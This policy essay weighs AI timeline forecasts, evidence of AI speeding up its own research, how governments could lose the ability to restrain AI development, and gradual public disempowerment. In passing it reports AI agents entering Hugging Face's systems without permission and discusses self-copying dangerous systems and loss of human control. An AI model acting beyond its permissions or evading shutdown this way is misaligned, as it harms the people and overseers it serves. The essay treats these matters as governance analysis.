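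Open Philanthropy defines transformative AI by its effects, so none of these dates is a forecast of it. The closest forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which also asked its panel how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% to the two levels above that, the lower of which includes agriculture. So they thought a change on the scale of agriculture or larger by 2040 was more likely than AGI by 2039. If they are right, society could change profoundly before any AI meets the strict definition of AGI, and there is less time to prepare than the AGI median of 2050 implies.

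### Does AI research speed itself up?

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used to estimate that the horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones in January 2026, the growth looked more like tenfold a year, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, which also predicted that the pace would soon slow again. The AI Futures Project's April estimate is a little lower, at 4 to 4.5 months per doubling, or roughly six- to eightfold growth a year.

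The Forecasting Research Institute's panel underestimated this trend, or at least was slow to see how far it had gone. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 some AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model that completed 3.1-hour tasks at that rate.

AI progress may have sped up because AI was helping to improve AI, but companies were also spending more money and using more computing power. METR tried to separate these causes in its report on Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks with the company, conducted about 15 interviews with employees and examined internal data, including results for unreleased models. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised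 by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, growth in training compute had not sped up, so it could not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The AI Futures Project takes this to mean that progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help.

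The estimate is less certain than the headline figure implies. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other ways of analysing the scores, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes every developer's models. Readers also cannot check most of the case for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may be a good reason, but the redactions leave governments unable to verify a conclusion that helped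 move the AI Futures forecasts by years.

Even if the figure is right, a doubled pace would become a runaway process only if each improvement made the next one come sooner. For example, if one generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each later generation took 80% as long as the one before, any number of generations would fit into five years (12 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 60 months), until some physical limit stopped the process. But if new ideas became harder to find as fast as AI got better at finding them, every generation would still take 12 months. A single measurement of the current pace cannot distinguish between these cases.

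METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but Zvi observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's analysis of them is among the parts Anthropic removed. Anthropic employees using its best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, which suggests a bottleneck. The employees may have exaggerated, however. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) warned that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

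Even an accurate figure of 12 would not make progress 12 times faster if other parts of the work stayed slow. If AI did four-fifths of a project instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining fifth, the project would go only five times faster. OpenAI's data somewhat resemble this example. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) describes agents doing 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, but rarely doing high-level planning. The article lists compute and hard-to-automate tasks as possible limits. OpenAI nevertheless aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

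The most direct evidence against the short forecasts comes from real work inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in practice than METR's trend or the original *AI 2027* scenario implies. He finds that the length of task AI could do inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. He attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real research is messier.

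Naam and METR could both be correct, because Naam had little Anthropic data and METR's estimate covers only Anthropic and only well-specified tasks. AI might be speeding up the parts of research that are easy to score while the rest is still limited by how fast people work. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 depends on AI removing that limit soon, and nobody has shown publicly that it will.

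Experts disagreed about this before the latest data came out. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people most worried about extreme risks usually think these are a few years away, not a few months.

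### Capability is not adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for a longer timescale in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it and reorganising work around those products are separate processes that move at different speeds. Reorganising work is usually the slowest. Factories, for example, took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign buildings, production lines and jobs.

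On this view, a sudden jump in AI capabilities wouldn't change society equally suddenly. Before a hospital can hand diagnosis to a model that has passed an exam, it needs evidence from its own patients, new procedures, trained staff and clarity about who is liable for mistakes. Where errors have serious consequences, managers and regulators have good reasons to go slowly, and they still decide how much authority to hand over. People would then have time to notice and correct problems, as they have with other technologies, and governments would do better to make society resilient than to rely entirely on stopping one invention.

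Some people who take short timelines seriously accept much of this. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. It gives the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI actually does half of those jobs, a 25% chance of lasting less than three years and a 50% chance of lasting less than ten. Personal computers, by comparison, took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, made a similar point about the "enormous inertia of the real world", reported in Romanian in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*.

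But some dangers don't depend on widespread adoption. One attacker with a capable model can carry out a cyberattack, even if the victim hasn't adopted AI. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without its permission. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can also use AI, for example to find and fix weaknesses before attackers find them. That is true, but hospitals, power companies and local councils would have to install the fixes. The slow adoption that protects people from disruption at work would also delay this, leaving them exposed to attack.

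Automated research inside a laboratory also avoids most of the usual delays, because the company that builds the AI is the first to use it. Anthropic's acceleration came from models it had not released to anyone else. At OpenAI, the median researcher using coding agents had gone from using them modestly to using more than $600 worth a day by mid-August. If a laboratory's AI started to improve itself rapidly, the rest of the economy might look much the same until late in the process. The argument from adoption is therefore strong for jobs, schools and public services, but weak for anything a few people or machines could do without everyone else's cooperation.

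### From a capability date to a deadline

Lifland said in November that he was very worried humanity "might no longer be in control of our future within 3-12 months". An OpenAI employee who posts as roon complained that some people use phrases like this to mean human extinction and others to mean a gradual loss of influence. Those outcomes could happen at different times, and may not coincide with the arrival of any particular AI, so a forecast of AI's capabilities alone is not enough to date a point of no return.

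Sometimes the chance to act ends before the capability arrives. Suppose events follow the AI Futures Project's order, with AI systems taking over AI research from humans and then building AI that can automate all white-collar work. If a government wants human experts to understand and approve the design of that later AI, they can do so only while people still follow the research. The post *Quickly, There's No Time* describes a fear that the systems would drift further from what people want with each cycle of development. If the drift began early, a check on the finished product might come too late to correct it. A government that treated the later AI's arrival as its deadline would therefore act months or years too late, depending on how long the AI systems took to build it. Waiting for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel to agree that AGI existed would probably delay the government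 even further.

In other cases the chance lasts long after the capability date. Suppose that in 2030 an AI becomes better than doctors at choosing medicines. In 2040 a parliament could still require a doctor to sign every prescription, because pharmacies are licensed and inspectors can check their records. The rule would be harder to introduce by then if hospitals relied on the AI and had trained fewer doctors, as Collingridge would have expected, but the parliament could phase it in while medical schools trained more.

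## What could take away governments' ability to restrain AI?

Governments can enforce a limit on how powerful an AI system anyone may build only if they can find the computers that companies build it on, and if building it takes so many computers that nobody can do it unnoticed. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could end these conditions, and whether governments could still halt the development of superintelligence if they later wanted to. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which wants governments to halt it, but the paper does not argue that they should do so now.

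### The regime he tests

The regime comes from a draft treaty that Barnett wrote with colleagues at MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations the chips carry out). They would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could carry out smaller ones. To enforce this, governments would gather AI chips in monitored data centres. Outside these, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

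These numbers are consistent. An H100 running at half its top speed does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

Governments would also track new chips from the factory onwards and restrict research that raises AI's general capabilities or undermines the threshold. The US and China would lead the arrangement and check on each other. People could keep using existing models, but the proposal is still drastic. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were both released in 2025. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing power as the ban would allow, and training gpt-oss-120b took about five times as much.

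Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. An earlier MIRI paper, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), conceded the same and suggested that governments meanwhile build an "Off Switch", the ability to halt AI development, without committing to use it. Barnett's paper is about what could take away that ability.

### Fifteen ways to lose the option

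Barnett sorts the possible causes into four groups. Governments may lose track of the chips. The threshold may stop working because developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing power or without a large data centre. Someone may train or release a dangerous model before a regime exists. Restraint may also become politically harder, for instance because states refuse inspections or because society has come to depend on AI. He also rates how easily governments could undo each development.

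| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | States cannot trust the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track the production of new ones | |
| Training threshold | | Training spread over many small sites; limits on research fail | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods, including longer "thinking" by finished models |
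| Dangerous models | | | Someone develops one; someone releases one; someone releases one that can run without human help |
| Politics | Influence of AI companies; states refuse inspections; nobody deters or punishes violations | Social dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes | |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Barnett rates three of the five political developments as reversible, but only one of the ten technical ones. These ratings are his own judgement, and he gives no rule for telling "difficult" from "almost impossible", so his reasons matter more than the totals.

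He also marks which developments can cause others. The central one is someone training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, which eight of the other fourteen can lead to directly. He defines the term broadly to include models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, models that could substantially help to develop such a model, and models that someone could modify to do either.

Today's models might already meet that definition. Barnett assumes that existing models do not, but he wrote before METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI. Nobody knows yet whether the models that AI is now helping to build will be dangerous. If they are, and if AI's contribution counts as substantial help, the event Barnett most wants governments to prevent has already happened.

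### Training takes many chips, running a model takes few

The regime concentrates on training because governments have the most leverage there. According to Barnett, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a cluster of a few chips can run it. A finished model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. The weights of the largest open models, which anyone can download, take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable disk. Governments can therefore restrict training by watching a limited number of large sites, but to restrict use they would have to watch every small cluster that might hold a copy. Even if a developer deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival state that no copies were left.

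The largest models need more than "a few chips". Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, which found that most people who download the biggest open models cannot run them. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, needs at least eight of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. Eight GB300s probably match or exceed 16 H100s, so the draft treaty might require them to be in a monitored data centre. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model on a widely used index, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below.

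Barnett considers it very likely that a dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster. Given these figures, that is less certain for the first dangerous model than he suggests, but it becomes more likely as small models improve.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

Better methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Barnett cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit, and the limit stays the same, the computing power needed would fall to the limit in roughly one to four years.

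| Yearly reduction | FLOP needed after three years | Time until it falls below the ban (10²⁴) | Time until it needs no approval (10²²) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 2 years | 4 years |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

At the low rate, the compute required for the run falls 27-fold in three years and the ban still covers the run, which leaves enough time to negotiate a successor treaty. At the high rate, it falls 216,000-fold, and the 16 H100s that anyone may keep could finish the run in about eight hours. The treaty would then be obsolete before most legislatures could ratify it.

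The high figure is probably too high for this purpose. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) derived it from models released between 2023 and 2025, using subjective weights for different levels of capability. The median across those levels was 16 times a year, and the forecast for the following year was about 20 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The analysis measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls. Developers can train models that use less compute partly on the output of stronger ones, so the compute needed for a capability that no model has yet may not fall as quickly.

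At the low end, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates of roughly 3 or 4 times a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. Anson Ho gave a best guess of about 10 times in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely publish how much computing power they used, and benchmarks become too easy before anyone can follow a long trend on them. A critic argued that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's earlier papers estimated, because the paper assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time.

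The effect is visible in real models, even without an exact rate. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scored about 126 on Epoch's capabilities index. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just over a quarter as much, and scored 148. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing rules presume a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. That threshold covers GPT-4 but not the much more capable Kimi K2.5.

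A cap on training might itself slow this erosion. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the innovations behind an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. At small scales, these innovations could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, or about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold. Much of the rest appeared only in large training runs. A University of Chicago team found in a guest post for Epoch AI that researchers had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and validate the most important advances. If both are right, people with small clusters benefit less from new algorithms, and a ban on large runs makes the next big advance harder to find.

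It is uncertain how reassuring this is. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at 10¹⁸ FLOP or less, at most a ten-thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty would require approval, so their results are weak evidence about a run of 10²³ FLOP. They also left out gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for most of the progress.

If AI research is automated, as forecast, governments will find it harder to restrain AI. Barnett thinks that they could hold progress back for more than a few months only if they also restricted research. He sees some hope of this because few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview them regularly and a secret programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. But if AI programs did the research, inspectors could not keep track of the copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*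 warns that if AI can improve AI software without more chips, safeguards that were adequate at first could quickly become insufficient.

### What critics say about compute thresholds

Some researchers think that thresholds based on computing power are the wrong tool. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), objects that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concludes that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". The same review cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can make a model more capable after the training that counts toward the threshold, for example by letting it reason for longer. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose usually takes less than 1% of the computing power used in its original training.

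*Beyond Training* compares existing laws and finds that none imposes duties based on how much computing power a company uses to run a model. It concludes, more mildly than Hooker, that thresholds are useful for picking out models that deserve a closer look, as long as regulators then test what those models can do and keep monitoring them after release.

The critics have the stronger argument about ordinary regulation. A regulator who can demand access to a company's model should judge it by its abilities, and use the size of the training run only to decide which models to examine. That approach works less well between rival states, because neither China nor the United States would let the other test its best military models. Chips and data centres are physical, so each side can count them, and a crude threshold may be the only limit the two could check. Barnett himself accepts the technical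 objections, and his table lists them among the developments that are almost impossible to reverse. They are reasons to revise the threshold often, which the draft treaty permits.

### Where the chips are

Recent data suggest that AI hardware is still concentrated in a few countries and companies, so governments may have more ability to restrain AI than the metaphor of a closing window implies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The group expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle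 held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Barnett acknowledges that most chips are in a few places, but he argues that a regime can fail even if governments track nearly all of them, because its success depends on the absolute amount they miss rather than the share. The smuggling estimates support his argument. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 is about 4% of the 17.1 million that Stanford HAI counts worldwide. Yet 1% of those smuggled chips, housed in one building, could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

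Tracking would also have to cover far more than the best-known AI labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI that add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Other organizations therefore probably use most of the world's AI chips.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, two years after any given day, the chips sold before that day would make up only about 16% of all the AI computing power ever sold. Governments that required tracking devices in new chips would soon cover most of the world's capacity, even if they started late. But each year of delay would multiply the stock of chips without such devices by 2.5, which would do a lot of harm to a treaty that has to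 cover nearly all chips, though little to a rule that only has to cover most of them.

### How soon an open model follows

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough hardware can copy, modify and run it. Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. The lag between the best closed models and the best open ones therefore shows roughly how much time a government would have to act after a company first offered a dangerous model to customers.

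Models with openly released weights trail the best closed models by months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Several earlier flagship releases were two to six months behind at release. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla finds 4.4 months. For hacking skills, the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The institute called released weights "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

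The benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are, and the lag is longer for versions that run on modest hardware. Raschka also notes that companies may reach a given score privately before they sell access to the model, so a government with inspectors inside the laboratories would have more time than these figures suggest. Without such inspectors, if today's pattern held, a legislature that took three years to pass a law would finish long after an open equivalent of a dangerous closed model had spread, even if it started work on the day the closed model appeared.

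However, the pattern depends on a few companies choosing to publish their models' weights. Moonshot, which makes Kimi, could stop, and so could Amazon, whose Ergo was the leading American open model in December and trailed by about six months. A government can also forbid companies under its jurisdiction to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. This would not require counting the world's chips or halting research, but users would lose the privacy, low prices and independence that open models offer. The ban would have to apply in both the United States and China, because a ban only in the United States would not cover the leading open models.

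### Is it worth acting before anyone can see the threshold?

Barnett recommends that governments start now with measures short of a halt: locating existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, funding research into monitoring, requiring developers to report on their models' abilities, and exchanging information with rivals. He reasons that some losses are irreversible, that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, and that these preparations cost little. On this reasoning, governments should not wait for clear evidence, because it may arrive only after the loss.

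The claim about irreversible losses is well founded for published weights but needs a qualification for algorithms. Nobody can make researchers forget a more efficient method, but governments can lower the regulatory threshold to match. If the required computing power fell tenfold a year, they would have to cut the threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations within two years. They would then be policing training runs that 16 chips can finish in a week, and universities and small firms would face rules meant for giant laboratories. Control would still be possible, but it would become harder and more expensive with each cut, as Collingridge described, and that change would be almost impossible to reverse.

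Barnett's second claim, that the threshold is invisible, also seems right. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do before someone trains it. But this means we could already have passed the threshold, in which case the preparations come too late, or it could be 30 years away, in which case governments would pay for them for decades before they mattered. Barnett relies on current trends to argue that it is close, but only some of them support this. Smuggling, cheaper training and automated research make restraint harder, while the five largest owners' growing share of computing power makes it easier.

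Without a date, the decision comes down to a comparison of costs. Let q be the probability that governments will one day want to restrain AI, and p the probability that early preparation then makes the difference between success and failure. If V is the value of being able to restrain AI at that point and C the cost of preparing, acting early is worthwhile when

p × q × V > C

With q at 20% and p at 25%, the product is 5%, so preparation pays if the option is worth more than 20 times its cost. For someone who puts q at 2%, the option must be worth more than 200 times its cost. People who expect AI to endanger humanity will set V so high that they accept almost any cost. For everyone else, the conclusion depends on whether the preparations are cheap.

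Barnett calls their costs "relatively small" and gives no figures. He is probably right about reporting rules, whistleblower protection and talks with China, which need few staff and are easy for governments to abandon. His claim is less convincing for chip tracking. The five largest owners hold their chips in big data centres that a government could list within weeks, but the remaining 29%, roughly five million H100-equivalents, is spread over many smaller owners and countries. Older chips lack built-in location tracking, so officials would have to find them through sales records, intelligence work and inspections. Washington watches China more closely than any other country, but ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power unless it makes suppliers identify their customers.

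Some restraints could also limit people's choices and concentrate power. Barnett wants governments to limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers to cloud services. A hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own machines would lose that choice, and countries outside the US would depend more on American companies. The rule would also give more business to the companies whose political influence Barnett lists as a threat to restraint. Chips that stop working unless they report their location would give whoever controls the system power over every owner. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their full treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they expect fewer than on the current path.

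The case for acting early is therefore strong for measures that are cheap and easy to undo. The case for acting early on a worldwide register of chips, or on limits on who may buy them, remains unproven until someone estimates the cost.

### Lighter rules and later crises

A full halt is the hardest proposed restraint on AI to achieve, and it fails if even one capable developer evades it. Barnett argues that his analysis also applies to slowing development or placing it under certain safety rules, because governments would need much the same monitoring. That holds if they want high assurance that their rivals are complying too. A country that slows down alone has limited time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause.

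The analysis matters much less for rules that accept more risk, as Barnett acknowledges. If a parliament makes AI companies liable for the harm they cause, the courts need a defendant with assets, whether or not there are untracked chips on another continent. A duty to test models before selling access to them works as long as the main sellers obey the law. Both kinds of rule can still work after most of the fifteen developments in the table. They work least well when model weights are published, because whoever misuses a downloaded model may be anonymous and can remove its safeguards.

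A crisis could also give governments back some of the powers they had lost. Barnett suggests that states may tolerate intrusive inspections, as the US and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons, once they believe the alternative is a race to catastrophe. Leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would probably also enforce the rules on others. He therefore rates most of the political obstacles as reversible. But a crisis such as a war between the US and China could have the opposite effect, because each side would want more powerful AI and neither would admit inspectors.

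A frightened government could stop most of the world's AI computing power by ordering the five largest owners to switch off their data centres, but it still could not recall a model that thousands of people had downloaded. For a dangerous system that could also copy itself from server to server, Barnett cites a RAND study of last resorts such as shutting down the global internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He doubts that even these would be enough, partly because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

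## Would the public lose influence as AI does more of the work?

A government that can still find the chips and inspect the data centres may not want to restrain AI, even if most of its citizens do. Citizens can put pressure on a government not only because it needs their votes, but also because it needs their work, taxes and cooperation. If AI could supply the work and the revenue, the public might lose influence even if elections continued. Voters could then have less time than governments to shape AI.

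### The argument in premises

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a loss of human control that requires no rebellious machine and no sudden jump in AI's abilities. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion from the incentives of states and companies. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these organisations cannot run without people's labour, taxes and cooperation.
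2. AI will eventually do most of this work better or more cheaply, and organisations that refuse to use it will lose out to those that do.
3. An organisation that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them.
4. Economic power can buy political and cultural power, so people who have lost the first will find it harder to defend the others.
5. The loss may therefore become irreversible before people manage to stop it.

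History supports the first premise. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the work of Charles Tilly, note that states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government risks losing their loyalty if it mistreats the people they come from, a risk it doesn't face with drones. Drago and Laine point to Silicon Valley companies, which badly needed engineers and so offered them share options, free meals and laundry.

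Elections might well continue, but Kulveit and colleagues expect they could matter less, because politicians would rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, write those laws and explain existing ones. People might even be richer than today while having less say over where the economy was heading. The researchers call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer secure basic necessities, for example because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

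*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would protect people's incomes but leave them dependent on a state that no longer depended on them. Drago and Laine add that a state that paid its people generously might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. This disadvantage would be small if AI made the economy much richer. If output grew tenfold, for example, a state could keep everyone at today's standard of living for at most a tenth of that output. Drago and Laine accept that abundance would soften competition between states but doubt that the competition would end, because tensions have risen lately despite record wealth.

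### What oil money has done to governments

No country has yet replaced its workers with AI, so Drago and Laine look at countries that depend largely on a natural resource, which political scientists call rentier states. Their governments earn their money from oil or minerals, so they have less need to tax their people or make them productive. These countries tend to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

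One of their examples, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is weak evidence of what resource income does to a government. The country has minerals worth over $24 trillion, and an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But most of that wealth is still in the ground, and the country has been through devastating wars.

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income, slightly above $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Each country had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog's explanation is that rulers in resource-rich states spend money on the public when they fear a revolt.

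So resource income alone does not determine how a government treats its people. That may offer little reassurance about AI, which could also remove a government's fear of revolt. Drago and Laine argue that a state with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could detect and defeat almost any uprising, and that a ruler who had bought off the public could always return to repression.

Norway is the standard counterexample. Oil supplies about 30% of the state's revenue, yet the country remains a democracy, and its sovereign wealth fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway may not be unusual among democracies. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not.

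They reply that Norway had a stable democracy and a capable, honest civil service before it found oil, and that few states can match this. That is fair advice to a poor autocracy, but it is weaker as a prediction about the countries that lead in AI, because the United States and its main allies had elections and courts long before they had AI companies. A better reply is that Norway's oil replaced only part of the state's tax revenue. Norwegians still teach, nurse, police the streets and serve in the army, so their government still needs them. AI might replace that work as well. Unlike oil, it will not run out, so a government would have less reason to keep other industries going.

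Drago and Laine also argue that technology has shifted power between rulers and ruled before. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could fight with it, and they dominated everyone else. When smiths learned to work iron, states could arm large numbers of infantry, and power spread more widely. The example supports the third premise, but it is weak evidence of how fast such a change would happen with AI.

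### Pensioners have votes but no employer

Pensioners are the clearest evidence that people can keep political power after they stop working. Vlandas reports in *Grey power, pension reforms and the politics of slow growth in Europe* that nearly 22% of the EU's population is 65 or over and that older people are more likely to vote. Governments respond to them. A 2023 London School of Economics blog post describes how the UK protected pensions while social investment was insufficient and wages grew little.

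How far pensioners vote for their own benefit is disputed. An article in The Political Quarterly reports that four in ten UK pensioners want more spending on education, while three in ten want more on pensions. The finding also counts against the idea that people stop mattering once they stop producing, because it suggests that voters will support spending on people outside their own group.

The comparison is limited because today's pensioners live off an economy that still runs on human labour, and the workers who pay for them have ageing parents and expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows whether the same arrangement would hold if nearly everyone lived on transfers funded by a few companies.

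Drago and Laine partly concede the point about voting. They list voting among the reasons powerful organisations care about ordinary people, and conclude that democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Their prediction that states would slash public spending is therefore much more convincing for autocracies. A party that left most voters without an income would expect to lose the next election, unless it could rig the vote or persuade people to accept this.

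### Job losses could mobilise people first

Jedlička (2026), a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues portray people as onlookers. He points out that the feedback in these accounts only makes things worse, whereas real societies also resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America went on strike partly to demand rules on AI. The people whose jobs AI threatens are now often highly skilled, which may help them organise.

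Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the loss of influence may not be enough for people to stop it, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them replace more workers. The researchers also expect AI to help states predict and suppress unrest.

Jedlička is right that they leave out too much of the conflict, but his own examples show that resistance can fail. He acknowledges that the effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. His objection does show that the order of events matters. A strike works while the employer still needs the strikers, and voters can still change the law before officials hand much of the government's work to AI. If many people lose their jobs before then, they could gain political influence even as they lose economic influence.

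Jedlička also expects some people to side with AI to protect their livelihoods, because they work for AI companies or for firms that depend on them. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists" confronting a resistance movement. Job losses might therefore split the public instead of uniting it against the companies.

### Dependence makes restraint more expensive

People who keep their jobs may also become less willing to restrain AI, as Collingridge's account of entrenchment suggests. Barnett expects people to see more to lose from restraint as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life. Investors in new data centres are already counting on further progress. People who have an AI companion, or who hope AI will find a cure for their illness, may also oppose limits. Barnett adds that job losses and criminal misuse could instead increase support for limits.

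The transition can also become harder to undo as it proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues describe how people stop learning a skill, and firms stop teaching it, once they expect a machine to take it over. If a tax office stopped training inspectors in 2028 because AI could check returns, it would have few experienced inspectors to fall back on in 2035. Individuals may also have little choice about using AI once most firms, schools and public offices deal with people through it. Anyone who refuses will find ordinary business difficult, much as most people can hardly go to court without a lawyer.

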